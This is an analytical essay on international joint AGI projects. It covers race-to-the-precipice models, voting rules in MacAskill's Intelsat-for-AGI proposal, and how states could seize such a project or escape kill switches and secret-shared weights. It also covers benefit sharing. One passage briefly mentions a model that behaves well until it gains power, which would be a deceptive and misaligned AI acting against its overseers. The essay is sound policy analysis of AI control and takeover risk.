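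China could also join the moratorium without sending scientists to the most secret parts of the project. Hausenloy and colleagues allow for this, and Belfield would offer China inspections of an allied project. But if American scientists still had access to the secret work, China would be giving up its own programme while its rival kept the knowledge, much as Baruch asked of the Soviet Union. Talks between Washington and Beijing have not come close to settling such terms. An arrangement that gave both countries the same access, or kept both out of the most sensitive work, would have a better chance, but it would require the United States to give up the control that makes an allied project attractive to it.

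## Does merging projects make development safer?

The case for a joint project usually starts from the claim that developers take more care when they have fewer rivals. Bostrom's version relies on a short mathematical model, which *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explains in full. In most later models, one developer takes fewer risks than two, but the models differ on whether two always take fewer than three. This difference matters because many proposed mergers would leave at least one rival outside.

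### The race model

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Every team receives 0 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner receives 1 and each loser receives 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who builds the AI, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

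Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses s, the runner-up can win only with a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth almost s − Δ to it. Accepting defeat is worth s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value of that outcome to the loser. Overtaking therefore pays if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

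To stay in front, the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity between the teams (Δ/e), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.4, it chooses 0.5. The runner-up then gets a payoff of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by accepting defeat. It could win only by cutting its own safety to just below 0.3, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the two teams merge, nobody can overtake them, and they choose complete safety.

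Additional teams make a close race more likely. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with all values equally likely. The average gap between the best two of n teams is then µ/(n + 1). For µ = 1, their formulas give these results:

| Teams | Average lead | Chance of disaster at e = 1 | Chance of disaster at e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No rival | 0% | 0% |
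| 2 | 0.33 | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 75% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 83% | 67% |
| 9 | 0.10 | 90% | 80% |

The percentages depend heavily on µ, which measures how much ability matters compared with taking risks. At µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is only 8 per cent with two teams and 19 per cent with five. Nobody knows the right value of µ for AI, so the table shows the direction of the effect but is not a forecast.

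A partial merger removes a competitor, but it can still make the race more dangerous if the trailing teams are the ones that merge. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and enmity is 1. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.2. If the top two teams merge and stay at 0.9, they lead the third by 0.5 and can raise their safety level to 0.5. But if the second and third teams merge and reach 0.85, the leader's advantage shrinks to 0.05 and its safety level falls too.

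Teams can also reduce enmity without merging. Armstrong and colleagues mention building trust, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims. With a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.2 or less would result in complete safety without a merger. Companies that owned large stakes in each other would come closer to that level of enmity.

### What the model assumes

The merged team always avoids disaster only because the model lets a team achieve complete safety by giving up speed. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI completely safe. A merged project would have more time and resources to look for a method, but it might not find one. If the best methods available gave a safety level of 0.7, a merger in the first example would reduce the chance of disaster from 80 per cent to 30 per cent.

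In his comments for *Superintelligence 28*, Miles Brundage said the model was probably too simple to fit reality well and that its main value was in testing assumptions. He also suggested that safety may make AI systems more useful if they work closely with people over long periods.

Suppose we change the model so that each unit of safety slows a team by only half a unit, because the rest of the effort improves the product. The runner-up then has to give up twice as much safety to close the same gap, so the leader can choose a safety level of 2Δ/e. With a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and an enmity (e) of 1, that level rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If each unit of safety slowed a team by only a fifth of a unit, the same leader could choose complete safety.

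In the model, each team makes one irreversible choice, but if AI improves gradually, as Brundage considered possible, developers can learn from small accidents and react to each other's behaviour. He also thought "AI" was too broad a category for planning collaboration, since collaboration might be much more urgent for some kinds of AI than for others.

One reader replied that policy should focus on cases where the incentives are bad, since the others will be resolved without it. That focus is reasonable for faults that customers can't see. People will stop using an assistant that gives wrong answers, but they have no visible reason to stop using a model that behaves well only until it has more power.

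### Two rivals or many

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, concludes that two is the most dangerous number of developers. In his model, every developer ends up with a product and decides how much its AI may do without human control. More freedom helps the AI compete for customers or power but increases the danger to everyone. The risk of catastrophe depends on the least restrained AI.

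In one of Polborn's examples, winning is worth a tenth of what a developer would lose in a catastrophe, and the contest moderately favours the strongest product. His formula gives a catastrophe risk of 6.7 per cent with two developers, 6.1 per cent with three and 4.5 per cent with five. If the contest strongly favours the strongest product, the risks rise to 42, 39 and 32 per cent. A single developer would win anyway, so it would have no reason to take any risk.

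The risk falls as developers join because a little extra recklessness is less likely to win a contest among many, while each developer still stands to lose at least its own survival in a catastrophe. Merging three developers into two would therefore raise the risk slightly, and merging two into one would greatly reduce it. This result has two limits. First, it assumes that developers settle on the safest of several stable outcomes. Complete recklessness is also stable, since a lone careful developer would only lose the contest. Second, the most reckless developer determines how much risk all the others take, so a merger that put that developer under careful management could reduce the risk even if it left only two developers.

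Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a different result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which assumes that firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total, each spends a larger proportion on speed, and the risk rises. In Polborn's earlier model, restraint used no resources, so firms had nothing to divide. The newer assumption fits frontier developers better, because a chip can't train the next model and test the current one at the same time. But the industry's total isn't fixed, since investors keep adding to it.

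The newer model also suggests that pooled compute could make development safer when there are few developers. With few firms, giving each more resources reduces the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe, although it also brings AGI sooner. With many firms, more resources increase that risk. Above a certain number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that a firm that stayed out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it might as well try to win. The researchers therefore suggest limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. They also find that a cautious public project could make private firms more careful without a merger.

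Any developer left outside a merger may react badly to falling further behind. In the race model, a distant runner-up gives up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between states, partly supports this, concluding that a lagging state avoids a risky technology until it catches up, provided that it is weak or only moderately hostile. But *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that the same line of work found that a larger gap increases the risk when enmity is high. A merger of American companies could therefore reduce the risk if China were confident of fair treatment, but increase it if China feared domination.

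There is also a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. People who fell behind tended to choose unsafe development. The data did not support the preregistered comparison between risk levels, so the study is suggestive at best. It also tested individuals in a game, who may behave differently from a company with a board and lawyers.

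### What rivals know about each other

A merger lets former rivals see each other's work, but in the race model, knowing about capabilities can make disaster more likely. With two teams, µ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. It is 56 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if each knows both. A team that knows neither can't tell whether the race is close enough for a small cut in safety to decide the outcome.

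Adding teams can also lower the risk of disaster when each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams take the most risks but rarely beat many others. At an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56 to 72 per cent when µ is 1, but lowers it from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent when µ is 6. Merging five teams into two in the latter case would quadruple the risk, although from a very low level.

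The race model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, but Emery-Xu and colleagues add an element of luck. In their version, a state with a performance advantage of 0.2 might win 55 per cent of the time if luck matters a lot, or 98 per cent if small advantages are nearly decisive. They find that public information is safer than private information except when small advantages nearly always decide the race. The leading American models have often changed places without driving anyone out of the market, which suggests that openness helps at present. That could change if developers believed the first to automate AI research would win everything.

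If rivals can see each other stop, they may not need to merge. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, consider two firms that can each stop development permanently. In several of their examples, when both firms can observe a stop immediately, neither takes the technology much further than a monopolist would. But both may race until disaster strikes if news of a stop travels too slowly, or if each suspects that the other will never stop.

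Slightly better monitoring can also make things worse at first, because each firm waits for proof that the other has stopped before it stops too. An embedded evaluator who reported only once a year might achieve little. The people who run these companies know the problem. Fudenberg and Koh recall that in January 2026 Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, while Amodei doubted that anyone could enforce one.

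*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that two firms can change speed at any time, so a pause need not be permanent, and that safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the best model gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is intermediate, they may race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, only restraint is stable. Restraint is harder to maintain when rivals can see new internal capabilities only after a delay.

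However, firms may keep racing at a level of risk far above what the public would accept. Suppose racing would increase both firms' profits by 10 per cent a year, and safety research advances half as fast as capability could. Both firms would earn more from restraint only if racing carried a disaster risk of more than about 5 per cent a year. At 4 per cent a year, racing would still be more profitable, even though the chance of disaster over ten years would be about one in three.

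A merged company that cared only about its profits would have no rival to fear, but it might still take a 4 per cent risk each year because most of the damage would fall on other people. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the motives for racing into impatience, harm to others and the contest for the prize. A merger is best at ending the contest. To deal with the harm to others, the project would also need owners or regulators who represent the people at risk.

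### How companies have behaved

Anthropic's rules have come to resemble the race model, in which the leader takes only the precautions that its lead allows. In February 2026 the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

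Yet later in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each unilaterally paused or delayed work, although their best AI systems were nearly level. The model predicts that companies with almost no lead will take almost no precautions, so it was too pessimistic about these two. Amodei says Anthropic had also given up part of a lead by holding back an earlier system. OpenAI's first pause followed a serious incident, which fits the idea that firms restrain themselves once they see the danger.

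These pauses are weaker evidence about what companies would do in the last months before AGI, because they lasted only weeks and no company had to let a rival take a permanent advantage. A company that makes no promise can also resume work whenever it likes. According to the University of Chicago, a credible commitment to move slowly should lead competitors to slow down too, so the loss of Anthropic's pledge matters more than its later conduct might suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found limited evidence that leading developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

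### The costs of size

A larger project usually takes longer to make decisions. If a project with a three-month lead needed 30 days of consultation at each of three stages, it would use up the whole lead without doing any additional safety work. Slow approval is useful before releasing a model, because waiting is usually the safe choice, but it is dangerous when a model is already misbehaving. Stopping a model must therefore require agreement from far fewer people than proceeding does.

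Merging can also replace several approaches to safety with one. Suppose three teams use different safety methods, and each method has an independent 20 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw that its designers miss. The chance that all three methods fail is 0.8 per cent, but the chance that at least one fails is about 49 per cent. A merged project that chose one method would have a 20 per cent chance of failing. Merging is therefore safer if a failure anywhere would be catastrophic, while keeping the teams separate is safer if the world would survive a failure and could switch to a better method.

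The world survived the attack on Hugging Face, and other developers could learn from it. This is an argument for having several separate projects at present capabilities. The case for merging them gets stronger as AI becomes able to do irreversible damage.

Experts who work together can also share a wrong assumption. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had calculated. Polborn recounts that they had treated lithium-7, part of the fuel, as relatively inert. Separate companies offer some protection against such mistakes, but less if they all build the same kind of model. According to *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), premature releases also become more likely as rivals' technologies become more alike. A joint project could preserve some variety by funding several internal teams and rewarding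 them for finding each other's errors.

Every additional member also gives thieves another target. If nine members each have an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking the model weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 per cent. After a leak, an outsider could catch up at little cost, and the project would lose the lead that was supposed to give it time for safety.

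Treating the leaks as independent is a simplification, because the same intelligence service might attack all nine members, or all nine might use the same faulty software. The yearly chance of a leak would be 5 per cent if the members always leaked together, and 45 per cent if no two ever leaked in the same year. The members' security would also differ, and a thief would probably start with the weakest.

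In MacAskill's plan for Forethought, each founding member would hold only part of the encrypted weights. Suppose any five of the nine parts were enough to rebuild the model. If each part had the same 5 per cent chance of being lost in a year, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least five would be about 1 in 30,000. Assuming independence makes the project look much safer than it is, because a method that defeats one member's security may defeat five. Splitting also mainly protects stored copies, because a data centre needs usable weights to run the model.

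Partners can share information without sharing model weights. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), on cooperation between government AI safety institutes, proposes sorting information by whether it is proprietary and how much harm a leak could do. Institutes would share low-risk findings by default, weigh whether to share those in a grey area, and share the most sensitive only with particular trusted allies. Safety research can be sensitive too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* points out that a joint study of how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure could require that country to reveal how the infrastructure works. Sorting information this way suits agreements between separate projects better than a full merger, whose purpose is to pool much of the sensitive material.

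### Restricting only the most dangerous capabilities

A joint project could also be smaller in scope. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that efforts to restrain AI can do more harm than good if they concentrate power and centralise development. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill proposes a narrower monopoly. The project would control only training runs that both exceed a certain size and target dangerous capabilities. Companies could train other large models themselves.

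He worries most about automated AI research, including chip design. He expects AI that can fully automate this work to improve itself extremely quickly. People might then have little time to learn how to control it, and a small lead could become a decisive advantage. His restrictions would also cover AI that could help create other catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens.

Governments could enforce this through permits, as in MacAskill's draft treaty. Alternatively, they could let companies train without permission but make it illegal to produce a large model that meaningfully improves automated AI research. MacAskill considers the permit system more restrictive but less risky. Because few companies can afford such large training runs, inspectors could test each model several times during training, and the project could place supervisors inside the companies. He compares the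 ban to the law on financial fraud, which works even though lawmakers can't describe every possible fraud in advance.

The project would also encourage AI that helps people cope with rapid change. MacAskill's examples include systems for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation and finding agreements that benefit both sides. Governments could offer grants or prizes, or promise in advance to buy a system that met a set standard. A rival country's access to some of these systems might even be welcome, since the United States and China could both gain if each had AI that was good at finding mutually beneficial treaties.

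Outsiders would have less reason to race if they could keep building useful AI and buying it from others. In the race model, this would lower their enmity, because they would lose less if the project won. The project could then take more care. Companies would also object less to a monopoly that left them most of their business.

The main difficulty is separating the two kinds of AI. Much AI research consists of writing and testing software, so a coding assistant that helps a bank may also help train the next model. Someone could also train a permitted model further to give it a forbidden ability. One reader asked MacAskill how a law could clearly define AI that automates AI research, and his proposal offers no precise definition. In Forethought's summary of the series, he says he is uncertain whether selective restriction is technically feasible. He would still accept a slightly greater risk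 from dangerous capabilities in return for much better tools for managing other risks.

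## Can the members restrain the strongest member?

A joint project can end a race and still leave one member in control of the AI it produces. Allies who join an American-led project give up their own frontier training, and with it much of their ability to resist if the project makes the United States far stronger than they are. The project's rules and mechanisms would then have to restrain the United States just when it had the most to gain by ignoring them.

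### How a project could become a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice, even if nobody planned it. Someone has to decide which principles the AGI follows, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would also settle unclear cases and approve changes. The board would therefore control the AGI and any systems the AGI went on to build. If these systems soon became superintelligent, the project might be able to automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise its own army, disarm other states without bloodshed and sabotage rival projects. It could still give power back, for example by publishing the model weights, but nobody could force it to.

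The argument assumes that people can make AGI follow instructions. A reader of *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, another version of the essay, objected that superintelligence would end up in charge no matter who formally controlled it. The argument also assumes that progress would be fast, would last, and would not depend on anyone outside the project. Suppose the project is three months ahead of its nearest rival and AI makes research 30 times faster. Those three months would bring as much progress as seven and a half years do now. If the acceleration ended after one month, the project would gain only two and a half years' worth, and rivals could begin to catch up. If the project still needed new chips from an outside supplier, the supplier could stop it.

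Forethought considers a rapid acceleration fairly likely but says nobody knows how fast or concentrated it would be, or how long it would last. MacAskill has since become less sure that it would be dramatic. If progress were slower, ordinary governments and competitors would have time to respond, and the project's internal rules would matter less.

A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government has an army and can take the company over. A national project has no government above it, although other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment unless it shared its model. An international project would be harder to restrain from outside, since it would combine the military power of several states and could include the whole chip supply chain. If the Netherlands and Japan joined, they would partly give up their ability to threaten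 to withhold equipment in exchange for a vote in the project, so the powers attached to that vote matter a great deal.

The notes to *Thoughts on AGI and world government* give a simple reason for having several governments in control. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the leader of a democracy would try to make the project autocratic. If n leaders had to cooperate to do this, and their intentions were independent, the chance would be 0.2ⁿ, or 0.16 per cent for four leaders.

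Leaders also influence one another, and a strong ally can pressure a weak one. If six governments had to agree and their intentions were independent, the chance that all six would do so would be about 0.006 per cent. If an authoritarian American president had a 50 per cent chance of winning over each of the other five, it would be about 0.6 per cent, or 100 times higher. If the president could seize the project, n would be 1 and the chance would return to 20 per cent. The 20 per cent figure is only illustrative, but the calculation shows that the chance depends heavily on whether one government can act alone.

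Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a project run by all countries. It cites a survey in which 64 per cent of people across 24 countries considered rule by a strong leader or the military a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the coalition. Forethought also argues that replacing one ruler with a coalition that represents 100 million people adds far more moral diversity than extending the coalition to all 8 billion. Counting people overstates the coalition's diversity in practice, because a handful of governments would cast the votes.

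### What Washington could decide alone

In MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI, governments vote in proportion to their shares: 52 per cent for the United States, 15 for the eight other founders combined, 10 for countries in good standing (outsiders that respect the project's limits) and up to 23 for later buyers. Companies and individuals who buy shares have no votes.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. The others have at most 48 per cent and can't pass anything without it. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. If all the shares carry votes, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points and the support of five other founders. Any four founders can therefore block a major decision. New Zealand, the Netherlands, Australia and Canada, which have about 90 million people between them, could do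 so.

The plan gives much less power to countries that join later. The founders together hold 67 per cent, just above two thirds, so the other governments combined could not stop a decision the founders agreed on. Even some founders might have little influence over daily business, because only countries that provide more than 1 per cent of the investment sit on the board. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15 per cent according to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get about 0.2 per cent and no seat.

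The list of major decisions in Forethought's draft treaty includes the choice of the company that builds AGI, limits on the principles it follows, and the release of models and their weights, but not the start of a training run. Allies could therefore refuse to let the project deploy a model, but they couldn't use their votes to halt a run that the United States wanted to continue. The list also includes enforcement of the treaty, so the United States could block any action against itself.

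### Shares without votes

If companies buy shares, each member's percentage of the vote depends on whether the companies' shares count toward the total. Neither the draft treaty nor the notes in Forethought's newsletter version settle this. If the project counted only shares that carry votes, the American percentage would rise as companies bought more shares.

| Who buys the 23 per cent | Total votes | American share of votes | Further votes needed for two thirds |
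|---|---|---|---|
| Governments only | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
| Half governments, half companies | 88.5 | 58.8% | 7 |
| Companies and individuals only | 77 | 67.5% | None |

Washington alone would have two thirds of the votes once companies and individuals held 22 of the 23 percentage points. It might also start with two thirds, because the project would sell these shares in stages. If unsold shares had no votes either, the total number of votes at the beginning would again be 77. The project would probably choose its main contractor and the AGI's principles during this period.

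The founders' clause would still require the support of five other founders, but it appears only in MacAskill's description of the plan. His draft treaty requires two thirds of the votes, so a United States with 67.5 per cent could make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty.

The opposite counting rule, which keeps non-voting shares in the total, would help the allies. If companies held all 23 per cent, a major decision would still need 66.7 votes out of 100, but only 77 could be cast. Opponents could then block it with 10.4 votes, fewer than the 15 that the smaller founders have.

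The original Intelsat avoided this problem by requiring 12.5 votes beyond those of the largest member. Under the same rule, even if companies bought every available share, other governments would hold 25 votes and the United States would need half of them. The United States would give up little by adding this rule and restoring the founders' clause if it really intends to share major decisions.

### How other organisations treat their largest member

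The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, also give larger contributors more votes. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), which its author calls a rough note, compares weighted voting with unanimity. Weighted votes make powerful states more willing to join but let them exploit weaker ones. Unanimity protects everyone but slows decisions.

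| Organisation | Votes of the strongest member | Rule for important decisions | Can the others act without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | US, 52% | Two thirds of votes and of founders | No |
| Intelsat from 1964 | US, 60.1% at first | Largest member plus 12.5 votes | No |
| Intelsat from 1973 | US, at most 40% | Two thirds of votes, or all but three board members | Yes |
| IMF | US, 16.5% | 85% for amendments and changes in quotas | No |
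| UN Security Council | One vote each | Nine of 15, with no permanent member against | No |
| ITER, a fusion project | Europe, 45.6% | Unanimity on the budget and many other matters | No |

A country doesn't need a majority to have a veto. According to GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division*, the United States can block IMF decisions that require 85 per cent of the vote because it holds 16.5 per cent. No other country can do so alone. The United States could therefore accept far fewer than 52 per cent of the votes in an AGI project and still prevent others from using the project against it. With 40 per cent, it could block major decisions but would need allies to win ordinary ones. The extra 12 percentage points in MacAskill's plan mainly let it win ordinary votes without allies.

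Each of the Security Council's five permanent members has a veto, and any seven of the ten elected members can together block a resolution by withholding their votes. Small states insisted on the high threshold to avoid becoming irrelevant, and the result is frequent deadlock. Suppose each of the nine AGI founders had an independent 10 per cent chance of opposing a sensible decision. If all nine had a veto, the decision would pass 39 per cent of the time. If it needed the support of the United States and five other founders, it would pass about 90 per cent of the time, leaving aside the requirement for two thirds of the votes. Deadlock is relatively safe when members are deciding whether to release a new model, but it could be disastrous if they had to agree before shutting one down.

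Intelsat's later rules come closest to restraining the leader. If all but three board members agreed, they could overrule the United States, whatever its share of the votes. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* also gave every state one vote in an assembly on general policy, where important decisions needed two thirds of those voting. If the AGI founders adopted the board rule, any six of them could overrule the United States.

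The United States might refuse to sign a treaty that gives its allies real power to restrain it, and the treaty would then be of little use to them. It stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, after failing to get weighted voting. Important decisions in the Authority's council instead need two thirds of the members and the consent of four separate groups of states.

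### What stops a government from seizing the project

Votes matter only while the leading member respects them. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, which Forethought published in 2025, left open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member that had gained a decisive advantage. To address this, MacAskill proposes distributing the data centres, giving every founder access to a kill switch and dividing the encrypted model weights among the founders. His draft treaty includes only the distribution of data centres.

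Half of the project's compute would be in the United States and half in other founding states. American soldiers or police could occupy every site in the United States, because a data centre has no physical defence against its host government, but they would capture only half of the project's chips. If training time depended only on the number of chips, a run that takes 90 days on all of them would take 180 days on half. Each of the eight allies, working alone with an equal share of the other half, would need almost four years. The United States could also take over chips belonging to private companies, so the allies would probably be in a weaker position than the equal split suggests.

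The kill switches are meant to stop the United States from using the data centres after it has seized them. MacAskill doesn't describe how they would work. If a switch worked by sending a shutdown signal, the host could block it by cutting the cable. Under Bostrom's system of keys, the data centres stop unless they keep receiving signed messages from abroad, so cutting the cable would shut them down. But the host could try to alter the chips so that they no longer checked for messages, and nobody has shown that tamper-resistant hardware can withstand a government with unlimited physical access.

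A switch that any founder could use alone would also be dangerous in ordinary times. If each of the nine had an independent 2 per cent chance of using it by mistake or losing control of it to hackers in a year, the chance of at least one false shutdown would be about 17 per cent. Requiring several founders to agree would reduce that risk, but the United States could then try to dissuade some of them.

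MacAskill thinks Washington might reject the switches. In the notes to the newsletter version, he suggests that each founder could instead own part of the chips and be able to destroy its own. This is easy to arrange for chips in a founder's own country, but if the allies destroyed theirs, the United States would have the only working data centres in the project. If Japan owned chips in Texas, destroying them remotely would raise the same technical problems as a kill switch.

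To protect the model itself, MacAskill proposes dividing the encrypted weights so that decrypting them takes at least six of the nine founders. He suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, which in practice could divide the encryption key instead, since it is much smaller than the weights. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two people should be able to recover it. Someone draws the line y = 7 + 3x and gives each person one point on it, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. With only one point, the line could cross anywhere. For a threshold of six, the method uses a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which having fewer points than the threshold gives no information about the secret.

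The mathematics is reliable, and six of the allies could decrypt the weights without the United States, a power their votes don't give them. But it protects the weights only while they are stored, and whoever controls the machines that run the model may be able to copy the decrypted weights. Some processors keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside the chip, but researchers with physical access to the machine have repeatedly broken such protections. Cryptographers also know how to split a calculation among several parties so that none sees the whole model, but this is far too slow for the largest models. MacAskill himself adds the condition "if technically feasible".

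If the United States copied the model, no switch could recall the copy. Even without a copy, it could train another model if it had the project's American engineers and enough chips. If the original run took 90 days, half the chips would be enough to repeat it in about six months. The safeguards would therefore mainly delay a takeover and make it visible, giving the allies time to withhold chips or threaten other consequences. A six-month delay could be very useful before AGI, but perhaps not after the United States had a working copy.

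The AGI's own principles offer another protection. Under the draft treaty, they should prevent it from being loyal to one country or one person, so it might refuse to help a government that had seized it. The government could then retrain it. The treaty requires models that nobody can realistically make unsafe, but developers don't yet know how to guarantee this against someone who has the weights.

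### When the interim rules end

All these rules are supposed to be temporary. MacAskill wants permanent ones within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. Forethought favors waiting because designing a world government is very hard, and people may do it better after more thought and with AGI's help. A temporary agreement also lets governments start before they have settled their disagreements.

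If the economy doubled every year after AGI, a scenario MacAskill considers, it would be 32 times as large when the initial rules ended five years later. The United States would have made most of the project's decisions during that time. An expert committee could decide when AGI had arrived, but choosing its members is not among the major decisions, so the United States could apparently influence when the five years begin.

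The more serious problem is that the members may miss the deadline. Intelsat's interim agreement, in the text published by the UK Foreign Office, required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and a conference within three months of it. But the interim rules applied until new ones replaced them, which happened three years late, and the United States tried to keep the interim rules as long as it could. Those rules also protected its majority, since newcomers could have at most 17 per cent of the votes and the American share had to be at least 50.5 per cent.

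MacAskill's draft sets a deadline but no consequence for missing it. If the initial rules continued, the United States could keep its majority by refusing to agree to new ones. If the treaty expired, the United States might keep the data centres on its territory and no longer have any obligations to the other members. The draft also has no terms for withdrawal, whereas Intelsat members could leave with three months' notice but had to pay what they owed.

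The IMF shows how hard it is to take away a country's veto. According to a Boston University analysis, applying the IMF's own formula to all its quotas would lower American voting power to 13.99 per cent, below the 15 per cent needed to block major decisions, and raise China's from 6.08 to 13.84 per cent. But changing the quotas requires 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States can block any change that would end its veto. The latest reform package would increase the IMF's quotas but leave the distribution of votes unchanged, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*. Vestergaarde and Wade describe a similar obstacle at the World Bank, where a shareholder can veto a capital increase that would reduce its share of the votes.

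The founders could avoid this by agreeing in advance on what happens if the deadline is missed. For example, the American share of the votes might automatically fall to 40 per cent on the deadline unless two thirds of the members had adopted another arrangement. The United States would then have a reason to negotiate before the deadline, and the rest of the treaty would remain in force.

Intelsat's permanent treaty adjusted voting shares according to how much each member used the satellites. Copying that formula would be risky, because a country could gain votes by running more AI. Forethought wants fixed voting weights because, if votes followed population, a country might use AGI to create huge numbers of digital citizens. But fixed weights could become very unfair as real populations changed, so the founders would need a schedule for revising them that no member could manipulate or block.

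## Who would receive the benefits?

Countries with few or no votes in an AGI project could still receive money or services from it. AI use already varies widely between countries. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more than half the population uses it in some countries, compared with less than 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance, Investment* reports that a United Nations scientific panel warned in July 2026 that the benefits won't spread fairly unless governments invest in infrastructure, skills and international cooperation.

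### Four things to share

A project can share its income, for example by funding cash grants from its profits. It can share ownership, which gives people a claim on future profits and a stake they can sell. It can also share access to the AI, or a say in how people use it.

Each kind of benefit can be shared without the others. In 1959 the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the modern three-point seat belt, and the company let other carmakers use the patent free of charge. The rest of the world got access to the invention but no share of Volvo's income. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) contrasts this with obstetric forceps, which a London family of barber-surgeons kept secret for more than three generations to protect its business.

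*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) also includes the resources for building AI, such as chips, data and technical skills, among the benefits that could be shared. Money is more flexible, because a government can spend it on hospitals or on chips. But a country that wants to depend less on foreign AI needs these resources, which are hard for an exclusive project to offer. Such a project can more easily offer income, ownership and access.

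### Why share at all

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to develop it. They treat this claim as separate from any right to govern the technology. One of their arguments, based on human rights, is that if AI becomes the best feasible way to provide basic health care or education, those who control it may have a duty to help. This argument is strong where people are very poor, but it no longer applies once everyone's basic needs are met.

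Another argument, which has no such limit, is that someone who can do enormous good with little sacrifice ought to do it, and an AGI developer may be in that position. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that although AGI is very expensive to build, the cost is small relative to the possible gain. They acknowledge that some philosophers care about the absolute burden on the giver. They also appeal to luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a high-income country, and neither child did anything to deserve the difference.

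These arguments support sharing but don't settle how much each country should get. There is also a narrower, prudential argument that outsiders who expect to benefit have less reason to steal the model, race against the project or sabotage it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, describes benefit sharing as a way to attract states that are not at the frontier. Sharing can also win customers for the sharing state's companies.

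A government with these motives may not help the people with the strongest moral claim. It would gain more from a deal with a middle-income country that has data centres and might train its own models than from one with a very poor country that could never do so.

### How much would each side settle for?

Sharing should be easier if people gain less from each additional unit of wealth. Economists often assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of wealth, so each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of welfare.

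Suppose two rivals each have a wealth of 1 and a 50 per cent chance of winning a race that leaves the winner with 1,000 and the loser with 1. If welfare is the natural logarithm of wealth, each rival's expected welfare is ½ ln(1,000) + ½ ln(1), or about 3.45, the same as from a guaranteed wealth of about 32. Each should therefore be willing to give up the race for a guaranteed share of just over 3 per cent of the winner's fortune, and an even split would give each about 500. If both were overconfident and put their own chances at 60 per cent, each would still accept about 63.

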